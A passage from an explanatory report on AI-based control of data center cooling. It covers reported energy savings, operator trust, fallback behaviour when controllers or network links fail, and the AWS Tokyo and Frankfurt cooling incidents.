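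Every 30 seconds, the controller planned a series of adjustments that minimized this cost:

cost = Σ q × (reading − target)² + Σ r × (setting − minimum setting)²

The first sum penalizes temperatures and pressures that miss their targets, and the second penalizes heavy use of fans and water. The weights q and r set how much each matters. Because the controller carried out only the first adjustment before planning again, it could correct prediction errors before they built up. It applied strict limits to the fans and valves but used the penalties to keep temperatures close to their targets, whereas Luo and colleagues' controller discarded actions that might break a temperature limit.

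A model trained on three hours of deliberate experiments ran the floor more efficiently than one trained on a week of data from the existing controllers. Those controllers had kept conditions too steady to reveal the effect of each setting, much as the fixed rules did at the Trane sites.

Lazic and colleagues then compared one day under their learned controller with a week under the existing controllers, which were separate feedback loops tuned by hand for each air handler. When server load was low and the incoming water was cool, the existing controllers had a lower average cost, 95 against 106 for the learned controller. With high load and warmer water, the learned controller cut the cost from 188 to 129. Overall, the cost fell from 142 to 117, which is the 17.9% saving mentioned earlier.

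That figure uses the controller's own cost formula, which doesn't match the actual bill. In dollars, server-floor cooling costs were about 6% lower when the controller worked to the same kind of temperature target as the existing controllers, and about 9% lower when it controlled the cold aisles directly. Lazic and colleagues say that a precise figure would need longer tests. Their paper credits DeepMind with showing that machine learning can improve PUE, and doesn't contain the criticism of DeepMind's 40% claim that *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* attributes to it.

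Savings were largest at high load, the opposite of the pattern at the Trane sites. The difference in equipment may explain this. Independent air handlers can end up with some running at full output while others do little, and coordinating them saves more when they all have work to do. A chiller plant near full capacity has less room for such savings.

### Learning only from records

Many data centers would not allow even three hours of random adjustments. Offline reinforcement learning needs none because it trains only on existing records. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this method on live equipment at a large commercial data center in China, in two rooms of servers for a large video-sharing website.

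The team had 15 to 20 months of records per room, taken every five minutes. Such records mostly show what the existing controllers did, so a model can easily overrate an untried action. Training therefore rewarded predicted long-run performance but penalized actions far from those in the records. It also penalized high fan speeds, wide valve openings and air that was too warm.

Two additions helped the model generalize from limited data. The team gave it a map of which sensors were near each other and which air handlers affected them. They also trained it to predict both forward and backward in time, and penalized it when the two predictions didn't cancel out. They call this time-reversal symmetry, a term from physics, but heat doesn't flow backward on its own, so it may be easier to think of the penalty as a consistency check.

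As the AI performed well, the data center's operator let it control more of the air handlers in each room, going from four to six and finally to all ten or eleven. The tests ran between January and December 2024 and totaled more than 2,000 hours, and the cold aisles never breached their 25 °C limit.

Zhan and colleagues report energy savings of 14 to 21% in the "DC cooling system", but they measured only the air handlers, not the chillers, cooling towers or water pumps. Their figure is the fall in the ratio of air-handler energy to server energy. In one room, the ratio fell from 4.42% to 3.40%, a saving equal to about 1% of the servers' power. The speed of the chilled-water pumps and the temperature of the incoming water hardly changed when the AI took over, which suggests that it did not simply shift the work to the rest of the plant. But the team didn't report the chillers' energy use.

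The 21% figure also comes from a single day in November, compared with a few hours under the existing controllers in May. A longer test is more convincing. The AI controlled four air handlers in one room for two weeks, and the existing controllers ran them for the next two. The AI used less cooling energy at every level of server load, and its advantage grew as the load rose. Switching between the AI and the existing controllers on alternate days would have made the comparison stronger.

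The data center wouldn't allow less proven methods in its server rooms, so the team compared the methods on a physical test rig with 22 servers and one cooling unit. Each method ran for six hours at each of three load levels, with a stricter limit of 22 °C. Zhan and colleagues' method stayed within the limit throughout, while two of the other learning methods saved energy but let the cold aisle get too warm.

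To avoid sudden changes, the controller averages its latest choice with the previous four. It makes a new choice every five minutes, so each one takes about 20 minutes to have its full effect. That delay is fine for saving energy but far too long for an emergency.

### Checking actions in a digital twin

A controller can also experiment in a simulation instead of on the plant. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) gives safety as the reason, since a controller that learns on live equipment could let it overheat. Some newer systems would keep using the simulation after training to check each action before it reaches the plant.

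*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing and checking actions with a digital twin, a computer model of a particular facility that stays in step with its real data. Several trained controllers each suggest an action. The twin simulates the results, and the software moves any unsafe suggestion to the nearest safe setting. It then sends the best one to a facility operator or control engineer, who can approve it, change it or choose a more cautious alternative.

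The tests took place only in the twin of a real data center. The best controller used 4.09% less energy for cooling than conventional rules and kept air temperature and humidity within their limits throughout. The twin's predictions of total cooling power were off by an average of 1.86%, nearly half the saving. Some of that error would affect both controllers equally and cancel out, but the saving in the real data center could still differ noticeably from 4.09%.

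A twin's checks also depend on how accurately it models the plant. If the model omits a partly blocked strainer, the twin may pass a setting that the real pump can't deliver. A drifting sensor can cause errors in the twin and the controller at the same time.

Human approval could catch some of these errors, but it brings back the workload that Google's operators complained about. Zhang and colleagues make approval optional and don't say how often they expect people to use it.

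They hope that showing operators the simulated results will help rebuild trust. They cite Uptime Institute surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI-based decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. Jadhav and Liu likewise expect operators of large supercomputers to hesitate to trust software whose reasoning they can't follow. They add that researchers have often tested learned controllers on air-cooled facilities, not on warm-water systems like Frontier's.

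### Liquid cooling, so far in simulation

*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation by Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, based on the Frontier supercomputer. It covers the liquid-cooled cabinets, coolant distribution units and cooling towers, and researchers can use it to compare learned controllers with fixed rules.

In a small version with five cabinets, the rules kept the servers between 20 and 40 °C for 77% of the time. The best learned controller did so for 96% of the time and cut the cooling towers' average power from 237 to 207 kW. It also kept temperatures in range more often than the rules in four larger versions, although it used slightly more tower power in one of them.

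The rules were a fairly weak baseline. The team adapted them from an ASHRAE guideline that wasn't written for data centers, and real operators would be unlikely to accept servers being out of range almost a quarter of the time. The simulation also doesn't model the temperature inside individual chips, so it can't show whether a learned controller would protect a processor that loses coolant.

To make the controller easier to understand, Naug and colleagues converted its cooling tower policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a setting. The tree had 1,695 nodes and was up to 17 levels deep, so an operator could trace one decision through it but would struggle to grasp the whole policy. They also used a language model to generate plain-English explanations of individual actions. In one case, a reviewer found that the explanation correctly covered why the coolant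 was warmer, but not why the controller had divided the flow as it had. An operator who relied on such explanations when taking over from the AI could get a plausible but incomplete account of what it had been doing.

### From simulation to a working plant

*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, finds that evidence from real deployments has not kept pace with the algorithms. Naug and colleagues propose closing the gap in four stages:

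1. Engineers train the controller in simulation and build the safety rules that will restrict it.
2. They test it on a small physical cooling system.
3. They run it in shadow mode at a real data center, where it receives live data and logs its decisions but doesn't carry them out.
4. It takes control of a less critical part of the plant under supervision, and more of the plant later if all goes well.

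So far this is a plan. The simulation covers the first stage, and the physical tests were still to come.

Shadow mode would reveal many of the problems that Luo and colleagues encountered during live control. Engineers could see when a faulty sensor caused errors in the software's output, or when conflicting limits left it with no allowed action. Operators could compare its proposed actions with those of the existing controls and question the strange ones before they affected the plant.

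Shadow mode can't show what the AI's actions would have done. If the AI would slow a pump but the existing controls maintain its speed, the next readings reflect the faster pump. The AI's predicted saving and its ability to recover from its own mistakes therefore remain untested. Even a long and successful period in shadow mode doesn't show how the plant will behave under AI control, or whether operators could take back control smoothly.

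Only live control can test that, so the fourth stage begins with a small part of the plant. Zhan and colleagues took a similar approach in their tests. The AI ran four air handlers while the existing controls kept running the others, which could have kept cooling part of the room if the AI had failed.

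## Who else uses autonomous cooling control, and what does it save?

Vigilent, a US software developer, began using machine learning to adjust cooling equipment in 2008, before Google did. Later users include Meta, the drug maker Merck and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. Most report savings, but the figures come almost entirely from companies that built, sold or bought the software. In a 2026 survey of data center owners and operators, fewer than a third of respondents would let AI control their setpoints.

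### Vigilent and the equipment makers

*Not Just for Google* (Branscombe, 2018) describes how Vigilent's software controls the air-cooling units on a server floor. Sensors across the floor record how temperatures respond to each unit, and the software sometimes turns a unit on or off briefly to learn more. It uses these readings to build an "influence map" of which units cool which parts of the room. It can then change temperature setpoints, slow fans or turn off units the current load doesn't need.

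Operators can also use the map to correct their impression of the plant. Cliff Federspiel, Vigilent's president, told Branscombe that a technician may hear a unit running, feel cool air coming out and conclude that it works, while the map shows that it contributes nothing to cooling the servers. A room with plenty of spare units may also have one spot that depends on a single machine. Operators who might have to run the room themselves would benefit from checking the map for these problems before something fails.

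Vigilent says its product has never caused an outage (Smolaks, 2025, *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*). The company credits safeguards that switch the room to full cooling if the AI has a problem. Full cooling wastes energy, but it doesn't require an operator to choose any settings. This fallback helps less when the cooling equipment itself has failed.

In 2018, Vigilent claimed that more than 600 data centers used its system. It said that Verizon was saving about 55 million kilowatt-hours a year at 24 of them, an average of roughly 260 kW per site. That saving can't be converted to a percentage without the sites' total consumption. Vigilent also said that NTT, the Japanese telecoms company, had cut its cooling costs by 32%.

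Some data centers get this kind of control from their equipment supplier. Branscombe reports that Hitachi Vantara, Siemens and Schneider Electric built Vigilent's software into their own systems. Siemens now offers a product that models airflow in the server hall and adjusts cooling units autonomously. Vertiv developed its own software to tune compressors, fans and condensers together, and claimed an efficiency gain of up to 15%. Airedale, a cooling manufacturer, advertises energy savings of up to 40% in Digiworld's *AI-enhanced Cooling System Optimizer reduces energy consumption by up to 40%*. Both figures describe the best case, so they are a poor guide to results at a typical site.

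### Phaidra's virtual plant operator at Merck

Phaidra, Jim Gao's company, sells what it calls a "virtual plant operator", a controller for whole chiller plants. The software runs in the cloud, reads live data from the site's building management system (BMS) and sends setpoints back to it. Sacra, an investor-research firm, says the software adjusts valves, pumps and fans every 5 to 10 minutes.

Phaidra's *Autonomous AI control of mission critical cooling at Merck* (2024) describes one of the company's first deployments, at a vaccine and medicine factory in West Point, Pennsylvania. The factory's four connected chiller plants have a combined cooling capacity of 60,000 tons, or about 210 MW of heat, comparable to a large data center campus. Merck had just finished several years of improvements to the plants and their control rules, so there was less obvious waste for the AI to remove.

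At first, the software only made recommendations. For a month in spring 2021, staff at one of the four plants reviewed them and entered the ones they accepted. When they rejected one, they gave feedback, which Phaidra used to improve the software. Phaidra reports that the plant used 16.2% less energy than under its standard rules and that its temperatures were steadier.

Merck then approved autonomous control of all four plants, which began in April 2022. By the end of that year, the AI was running each plant an average of 84% of the time, leaving almost four hours a day without it. Operators could return a plant to local control at any time, for example to work on equipment. The hours without the AI would have shown them how the plants behaved under the ordinary rules, though that isn't the same as practicing manual takeover.

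The autonomous results were weaker than those of the month-long demonstration. Phaidra and Merck concluded that the four controllers were each optimizing one plant even though the plants shared a cold-water loop, so in early 2023 Phaidra added a fifth controller to divide the load among them. That explanation is plausible, but the demonstration's one month at one plant may also have been unusually favorable, or staff may have improved its results by rejecting poor recommendations. Phaidra says performance has kept improving since, but its account gives no later percentage. Its headline saving for "autonomous AI control" comes from the demonstration, when people were still making the changes.

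### Live use at Meta and Microsoft

Meta has used AI since 2021 to set how much air it supplies to its data centers. Conditioning that air takes electricity and water. In one pilot region, Meta reports average savings of 20% in supply fan energy and 4% in water across various weather conditions. Because fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, cutting airflow by about 7% is enough to cut fan power by 20%. The 20% figure covers only the supply fans, so the saving in total cooling energy was probably smaller.

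*The intelligent loop* (Talib, 2025) describes Meta's system differently, saying that it adjusts water temperature and coordinates chillers and pumps. Meta may have more than one system, or the description may be imprecise. Talib describes Microsoft's projects as pilots that focus on predicting heat loads and on eliminating water use in liquid-cooled and mixed facilities.

Talib also lists Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre as a live user, with cost savings of 11 to 15% from reinforcement learning. But Chauhan, in *AI-Driven Predictive Control for Data Center HVAC Systems*, attributes the same range to an academic study, so it is unclear whether the figure comes from the center's everyday operation.

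### Why AI workloads strengthen the case

AI computing gives data centers a reason to automate cooling even if they don't care much about the energy bill. When a large training job starts, thousands of processors begin work together, and their power use can jump from idle to maximum within seconds. At a constant flow, the coolant's temperature rise is proportional to the heat it absorbs:

temperature rise = heat output ÷ (mass flow × specific heat)

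For example, if coolant warms by 5 °C in a rack that draws 30 kW, it will warm by 20 °C when the rack draws 120 kW, unless the flow increases.

The usual controller in a coolant distribution unit (CDU) reacts to the coolant's temperature, so it does nothing until warmer coolant reaches its sensor. Phaidra (2026) puts the delay at three to five minutes. Processors may slow down in the meantime to protect themselves, so many sites keep the coolant colder than necessary to allow for temperature spikes.

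Phaidra's newer controller, developed with NVIDIA, CoreWeave and the data center company Applied Digital, monitors the power that each rack draws. Power rises before the coolant warms, so the controller can change the CDU's setpoints early, which engineers call feed-forward control. Phaidra says this cuts the delay to under 10 seconds. An operator would struggle to read an alarm and change a setpoint in that time.

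The companies compared the software with conventional controllers on NVIDIA and CoreWeave systems running live workloads. The software reduced temperature overshoot, which is how far the coolant rises above its target temperature when load suddenly increases, by 75 to 80%. Phaidra's *Liquid Cooling Agent* says that spikes of 5 to 6 °C fell to about 1 °C. In March 2026, Phaidra and CoreWeave said they were extending the software across CoreWeave's liquid-cooled fleet.

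These results don't show how much of the improvement came from AI. The conventional controllers responded only to temperature, while Phaidra's also had the power readings. A simple rule that increased cooling in proportion to rack power might have achieved much of the benefit. Phaidra's *Creating AI agents for gigawatt-scale AI factories with NVIDIA Omniverse DSX Blueprint* (2025) offers some evidence that learning helped. The controller first trained in a simulation of an NVIDIA cluster, and its performance improved further after several hours of learning on the real system.

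The business case also differs from Merck's. Phaidra estimates that a 1 GW AI data center represents a $200 billion revenue opportunity, so every 1% of inefficiency costs $2 billion. Those are a vendor's numbers, but they help explain why Phaidra now promotes computing output as well as energy savings.

Smaller spikes let a site run warmer coolant, which reduces the work its chillers have to do, but also removes the safety margin that colder coolant provided. If the AI then stops, the conventional controller takes over again, with its delay of several minutes and less room for error. Operators could lower the temperature setpoint again, but they would need to do so before the next jump in load. Talib asks whether AI should become essential to a cooling plant, or whether the plant should always be able to run safely without it, if less efficiently. Merck's plants routinely ran without AI,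 but this may be harder for a liquid-cooled site that relies on it to keep its coolant warm.

### Comparing the savings

Uptime Institute warns that published savings are not always directly comparable. The main figures measure different things over very different periods:

| Software | Reported saving | Compared with | Length of test | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's direct control | About 30% less power per ton of cooling | Performance before AI control | About nine months | Google |
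| AI in the Trane trials | 9% and 13% of chiller plant energy | Tuned rules on alternate days | Three months | The developers and Trane |
| Lazic and colleagues | 6–9% of server-floor cooling cost | Existing controllers | About a day, against a week | Google |
| Zhan and colleagues | 14–21% of air-handler energy per unit of server energy | Existing controllers | Over 2,000 hours in total | The developers |
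| Phaidra at Merck | 16.2% of one plant's energy | The plant's standard rules | One month, with staff making the changes | Phaidra |
| Vigilent at NTT, in Branscombe | 32% of cooling cost | Not given | Not given | Vigilent |
| Meta | 20% of supply fan energy | Operation without the AI | Various weather conditions | Meta |
| Chauhan | 15–25% of cooling energy | Air supplied at a fixed 22 °C | Several days, simulated | The developer |

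No independent party measured any of these savings. The Trane trials are still the most convincing, because they alternated between the AI and well-tuned rules on the same equipment. A site with good existing controls would probably save closer to 10% than to 30 or 40%.

Some of the 15 to 25% saving in Chauhan's simulation came from allowing a warmer room. The simulated rule-based controller always supplied air at 22 °C, while the AI could let the air entering the servers reach 27 °C. A poor baseline like this can make any new controller look good. Chauhan also tried the AI controller on one real cooling unit, but only briefly.

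*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* found that the Frontier supercomputer's cooling pumps ran at roughly fixed speeds for each season and moved 2.9 times as much water as the equipment needed to stay within its temperature limit. If pump power rises with the cube of the flow, that takes about 24 times the minimum pump power. In a simulation, adjusting the flow and water temperature saved 27.8% of the energy, even with limits on how fast the equipment could change. The method was conventional mathematical optimization without machine learning, so a site with this much waste may not need AI to remove most of it.

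The percentages also leave out the cost of installing the controls. Talib recommends placing temperature, pressure and flow sensors every five to ten racks, and the operator has to buy, calibrate and maintain them.

Some well-known figures have changed as people repeated them. Chauhan writes that Google's 40% cut in cooling energy lowered one site's PUE from about 1.45 to 1.25. Google reported a 15% cut in overhead, which would have lowered 1.45 only to about 1.38. A later paper wrongly says that Lazic and colleagues criticized the 40% figure, but they don't cite the 2016 announcement that contained it.

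### How many data centers use it, and how far they trust it

It is hard to tell how many data centers use AI control. In 2018, an Uptime Institute analyst told Branscombe that software which automatically adjusts setpoints or fans could be in as much as 15 to 25% of the market. Zhan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most data centers still relied on manually tuned local controllers.

Uptime's recent surveys measure willingness instead of use. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *Global Data Center Survey 2025*, asked 630 respondents which operational decisions they would allow an adequately trained AI to make. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, put the same question to 613:

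| Task | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as setpoints | 35% | 31% |
| Arranging staff shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Changing equipment configurations | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

With samples of this size, the drop from 35% to 31% could well be chance. The gap between analysis and control is much larger and appears in both years. Most respondents would trust AI to detect that a chiller was performing poorly, but not to change its setpoint. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier fall in trust from 76% to 58%, because until 2025 Uptime asked a single yes-or-no question about AI.

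The survey didn't specify a type of AI, so someone thinking of a chatbot that invents facts might answer differently from someone thinking of Vigilent's software. Smolaks lists other objections, including loss of control, unclear accountability and harm to how staff acquire skills. He expects data centers to favor advisory software in the short term. It saves less energy than automatic control, but it lets operators judge the AI's decisions before they give it control, as Merck's staff did.

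Public case studies might change some minds, but there are few, so cautious buyers have mostly vendors' claims to go on. Donnellan and colleagues say that companies with experience of specialist AI are reluctant to share their results because they fear losing a competitive advantage.

More vendors are making such claims. Uptime Institute's *The Vendor Perspective* (2026) reports that 37% of the equipment and service providers it surveyed offered AI features, and that cooling optimization was one of the two most common uses. About three in four said concerns about data quality made at least some customers hesitate. Yet in Uptime's survey of data centers, over 90% of respondents on average were very or mostly confident in their own operational data. Some of that confidence may be misplaced, given the stuck and mislabeled sensors found in the Trane trials.

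### Language-model assistants for facility staff

The controllers described so far mostly use older kinds of machine learning. In August 2025, Talib wrote that data centers were not using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to optimize chilled water. Vendors have since begun selling language models to facility teams as assistants that investigate problems and suggest what to check.

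Phaidra introduced its Prism software in March 2026. In a case study, Phaidra says Prism detected early signs that a customer's chillers were deteriorating, and that operators then traced the problem to more than 50 malfunctioning fans. The company says this saved the customer over $700,000 by avoiding unnecessary upgrades, but Phaidra chose the case and calculated the savings itself.

Aligned Data Centers deployed Prism in September 2026. Its chief technology officer, Michael Welch, says in a testimonial on Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure* that such systems "don't replace our teams' expertise - they amplify it". A controlled comparison would be needed to establish whether Aligned's operators now diagnose faults faster, or would do worse without Prism.

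In March, the data center services company Salute announced a partnership with Phaidra to help customers build and run high-density sites (Salute, 2026). In December, Phaidra announced wider support for NVIDIA's AI data center platform. Neither announcement is evidence of how operators perform with the software.

Language models also have trouble with the number of sensors in a data center. In their talk *Semantic Blindness*, Singh and Levstik (2026) discussed how 500,000 sensors had confused one model. A reading of 12 °C could be normal in one pipe and a sign of failure in another, so a model needs to know where each sensor is and which machines depend on each other. Experienced operators know much of this from memory.

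Some sites have also used language models to draft operating procedures. Smolaks says an experienced manager should always review these drafts. For an emergency operating procedure, the reviewer would ideally walk through the steps at the equipment, because a wrong valve number can look right on paper and operators might otherwise not notice it until the cooling has failed.

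## What happens when the controller or its network link fails?

If an AI controller stops or loses its connection, the plant should automatically return to its on-site rules. Some sites switch to this local fallback routinely, but most of the public evidence comes from planned switches at healthy plants. Two incidents at Amazon, in Tokyo and Frankfurt, better show what can go wrong. Ordinary cooling controls failed at both sites, and in Tokyo the failure also disabled two backups.

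### Why the controller often runs in the cloud

Google and Phaidra both run their controllers in the cloud, which provides plenty of computing power for retraining and lets a vendor update the software for many sites at once. But each instruction depends on the site's internet connection and on the cloud provider's login, storage and computing services.

If a controller needs five services that each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all five are working about 99.5% of the time. At least one is down for about 44 hours a year.

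Those hours may all come in a single outage. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had an outage that lasted more than 14 hours, with different services failing at different times, according to its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). A controller that relied on all of those services could have missed well over 100 of the instructions due every five minutes.

The software can also run on site. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a cooling controller that runs and retrains on one small computer in each building, but so far it has run only in shadow mode, at a hotel. There is more operating experience in agriculture, where *IOGRUCloud* (2026) draws on seven years of climate control at more than 30 indoor growing sites. Some of these sites lost their internet connection for hours or days but kept operating normally, because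 all the control logic ran on site and the cloud only helped to optimize it.

Google also keeps its backup rules and fast feedback loops at the data center, so losing the cloud should reduce its energy savings but not interrupt cooling. But Mission Critical's *Protecting BMS infrastructure from downtime* notes that some sites may run the BMS in a public cloud. At such a site, a lost link could remove the rules along with the AI and leave each machine running on its own controller.

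### A lost link, step by step

Designs differ, but a typical fallback goes like this:

1. The on-site system stops receiving the AI's heartbeat signal.
2. It waits for a set time, in case the signal returns.
3. It holds the last good settings or moves the plant to a neutral state.
4. It gradually hands control to the fixed rules in the BMS.
5. It alerts the staff.

A missing heartbeat can be a false alarm. Johnson Controls' *BACnet System Integration troubleshooting guide* describes how a network controller that is too busy to communicate on its turn then lists working devices as offline. The opposite error is more dangerous, because the connection can look healthy when no usable instructions are arriving. Ali and colleagues found that 78 of their 104 units were reporting "ACTIVE" while the command was empty. Their tests caught the fault before it could have any effect, but a heartbeat check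 alone would have missed it.

In Johnson Controls' *Network occupancy override timeout* (2024), an air-conditioning controller waits 15 minutes by default before it returns to a preset state. If an AI sent instructions every five minutes, the controller would miss three in that time. A shorter wait would mean fewer missed instructions but more unnecessary switches. Whatever its length, the timeout is for slow changes in weather and load, not for a sudden loss of coolant.

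Engineers also disagree about what the plant should do next. Engineered Systems' *The solution is complex when the equation is "N+1 = which controls?"* raises the question of whether equipment should stay as it was or switch on when its controller fails, and how fast a fan or pump should then run. Holding the last settings avoids a sudden change but becomes riskier as conditions change. For example, at a fixed flow, water that warms by 8 °C while cooling a 600 kW hall will warm by 12 °C if the load rises to 900 kW. Full cooling avoids this problem but uses more power and requires every machine to respond.

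A gradual handover has a drawback too, because it can delay the response to an emergency. Ali and colleagues let their AI move a valve by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, measured from the last command carried out, whoever issued it. This limit prevents a sudden jump when control changes hands, but a fully closed valve would take 50 minutes to open completely. A fallback with the same limit would need a way to move valves faster in an emergency.

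If the alarm uses the same internet connection as the AI controller, it can fail when that connection does. Staff may then keep interpreting the plant's behavior as if the AI were still running the plant.

### What the AI leaves behind

A command can stay in effect after the controller that sent it fails. Many building systems communicate through a standard called BACnet, which gives each adjustable value 16 priority slots for commands. According to the OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization*, the device uses the command in the highest-priority filled slot, or a stored default if all the slots are empty.

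Suppose the AI writes a chilled-water setpoint of 9 °C in slot 8, while the fixed rules write 7 °C in slot 12. The chiller uses 9 °C because slot 8 has higher priority. If the AI then stops and nothing clears slot 8, the chiller will keep using 9 °C even though the rules are still sending 7 °C. Schneider Electric's *How to Relinquish a BACnet point/value at a given priority* (2018) covers this kind of fault, in which a local program can't change a value because another process still holds it. An operator could spot the problem more easily if the screen showed which slot was in use, as a University of Calgary building standard requires.

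Reconnecting can also cause errors. Schneider Electric's *Is there a setting that will retransmit a BACnet point* describes devices that come back online with their own default values. The supervising software can resend the intended values at regular intervals, but only if someone has enabled that feature.

Bad data is harder to deal with. Luo and colleagues' controller can fill a short gap in sensor readings with an earlier value, which is reasonable unless conditions are changing quickly. Phaidra's *Virtual Plant Operator Technology* (2024) describes checks for stale data, outliers and sensor drift, and the software hands control back to the site if it finds drift. But the fixed rules usually read the same sensors, so switching to them doesn't correct the fault.

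Switching to fixed rules when the AI fails might make things worse if the AI had been compensating for a faulty sensor. In the Trane trials, the AI had learned to compensate for a chiller sensor that read 2 °F too high. If a sensor instead read 2 °F too low, the AI could learn to set that chiller to 43 °F to get 45 °F water. Fixed rules that set the chiller to 45 °F would then produce 47 °F water, which is above the limit.

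The AI may also leave the plant in a state the rules would never have produced. Luo and colleagues' AI generally chose colder condenser water than the rules did. Their sites let each chiller start or stop only once every two hours, so if the AI stopped a chiller ten minutes before the link failed, and the local controls enforced the same limit, the rules could not restart it for 110 minutes.

The fallback rules can go out of date. An AI that retrains every day can adapt to a new pump, but somebody has to edit the rules to account for it. If nobody does, the problem may go unnoticed as long as the AI runs well. Trane tuned its rules before the trials, so its fallback was probably better than most.

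Successful AI control could weaken the fallback further. Phaidra starts with tight limits and loosens them as operators gain confidence, which lets the AI take the plant into states that earlier fallback tests didn't cover. The company also expects better control to reduce the need for "over-redundancy" in new facilities. If owners install fewer spare machines because they trust the AI, less equipment will be available when the fixed rules take over.

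### Tokyo, August 2019

On August 23, 2019, servers in part of Amazon's Tokyo region began to overheat and shut down at 12:36 pm. Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon EBS Service Event in the Tokyo Region* (2019) traces the failure to the system that controlled and optimized the cooling. The system ran on several computers so that it could keep working if one failed. While it was switching away from one of them, a bug in third-party software made it exchange so many messages with the cooling equipment that it stopped responding.

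Amazon had designed the cooling to go to maximum if this happened, and in most of the data center it did, but in a small part it shut down instead. Operators then tried to bypass the control system and start "purge" mode, which quickly blows hot air out of the building, but that failed too. Both backups failed because the programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that ran some of the air handlers, had also frozen.

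With the control system down, the operators could see very little of the cooling plant's condition. They had to inspect and reset each affected machine by hand, and discovered the frozen PLCs while doing so. Cooling returned at 3:21 pm, two and three-quarter hours after the first servers shut down. Most of the affected services had recovered by 6:30 pm, though some hardware had failed.

Manual takeover worked, but too late to keep the servers running. Amazon disabled the type of failover that had triggered the bug and trained local staff to recognize and fix the problem. It also began changing purge mode to bypass the PLCs completely, as in its newest designs. The company was confident that if something similar happened again, staff could reset the system before customers noticed.

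Spare computers didn't help in Tokyo, because the fault began while the system was switching between them. Stein and Gill (2018), in *Data Center Controls Reliability*, warn that redundant controllers can make a system less reliable by adding complexity and points of failure. In their experience designing these systems, poor design and implementation of controls cause more major cooling failures than mechanical faults do, though they don't give figures. Their basic rule is that the failure of one controller should never cause a loss of cooling.

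### Frankfurt, June 2021

On June 10, 2021, a control system failed at an AWS data center in Frankfurt and disabled several air handlers, according to Amazon status posts reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2021). Customers began to lose connections at 10:18 pm local time as servers and network equipment switched off in the heat.

Amazon said its operators would normally have restored cooling before customers noticed. But a fire suppression system went off without a fire and released a chemical that removes oxygen from the air. Staff had to evacuate and wait until the fire department had inspected the building and the air was breathable again.

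Temperatures were falling by 11:36 pm, although the posts don't explain what restarted the cooling. At 12:26 am, engineers were working remotely because they couldn't enter the building, and they were still waiting to get in at 1:12 am. DCD's *AWS Frankfurt shuts down when safety systems evacuate staff, block access* says they were kept out for about an hour, but based on Amazon's timeline, it may have been closer to three.

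Proficloud's *AWS outage June 10 2021* (2021) warned customers of its industrial cloud service that a firmware fault might stop some of their controllers from reconnecting after the outage until they were rebooted. A site that relied on a similar link for AI control might have had to restart equipment by hand after the cloud recovered.

Amazon doesn't mention machine learning in either account. It blamed the Tokyo failure on a bug in conventional software. It hasn't explained why the Frankfurt control system failed, and its list of detailed AWS incident summaries includes Tokyo but not Frankfurt.

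### Has an AI controller caused an outage?

None of the accounts of AI cooling from Google, Phaidra, Meta or the Trane trials describes an outage caused by the AI, and Vigilent says its product has never caused one. This is only weak evidence that no such outage has happened, since these companies built, sold or used the software, and data center owners rarely publish detailed incident reports. The Stack's *AWS outage halts Coinbase trades* (2026) reports that an AWS data center in Virginia overheated in May 2026, but it doesn't identify the cause or mention an AI controller.

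The closest documented faults to a controller or network failure are much smaller ones from the Trane trials. The fallback worked when conflicting limits left the AI with no allowed action. The unnoticed sensor faults are less reassuring, because the AI sometimes kept using bad data until the plant returned to rule-based control.

### When the cloud is in the building it cools

A cloud company can end up running a building's cooling software on servers inside that building. If the hall overheats and its servers shut down, the cooling controller shuts down too, just when the plant needs it. Google hasn't said whether its cooling software runs in the buildings it controls.

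Moving the controller to another building removes the most obvious circular dependency, but the two buildings may still share services. During the 2025 outage, Amazon confirmed that several of its services, including login checks, depended on Northern Virginia even for customers elsewhere.

A failure can also disable the tools people need to fix it. After an outage in December 2021, AWS (2021) reported that its monitoring, internal DNS and authorization services shared one internal network. When that network became congested, engineers lost some of the monitoring they needed to find the fault. Similarly, a cooling plant operator could be unable to log in to the BMS because the login service runs on an overheated server.

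When the operators in Tokyo lost the control system, they could no longer monitor the equipment, which slowed their manual work. Facility staff therefore need screens, alarms and logins that don't depend on the cloud or on the servers being cooled. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* (2026) likewise calls for independent monitoring.

### A remote path into the plant

A cloud controller needs remote access to change the plant, and an attacker could try to use the same access. Automated Logic's *The Controls Mandate* (2026) cites a 2025 study of more than 467,000 building management systems, in which three in four companies had facilities vulnerable to attack, often through insecure internet connections. Automated Logic sells building controls, and one weak building may be enough to count a company as vulnerable, so the share of exposed data centers could be much lower. Control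 Global's opinion column *Microsoft Australian East Data Center control system cyber incident* (2023) argues that data center operators have focused on protecting their computers and networks, with less attention to the plant's controls.

Local limits reduce what an attacker could do with the AI's login, provided the cloud software can't change them. An attacker could still choose the warmest permitted water and the fewest permitted chillers just before a hot afternoon, and every setting would pass the checks. Phaidra's software returns control to the site if it detects a breach, but a careful attacker may go undetected.

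Ali and colleagues restrict access further by letting only one program communicate with the BMS. That program can send commands only to units that the system lists as live, and the AI has no direct connection to the valves.

If operators suspect an attack, they can cut the connection and run on the local rules. They can make that decision much more easily if they already trust the fallback. Permanently removing remote access would hamper recoveries like the one in Frankfurt, which engineers had to begin from outside the building.

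### The case for this design

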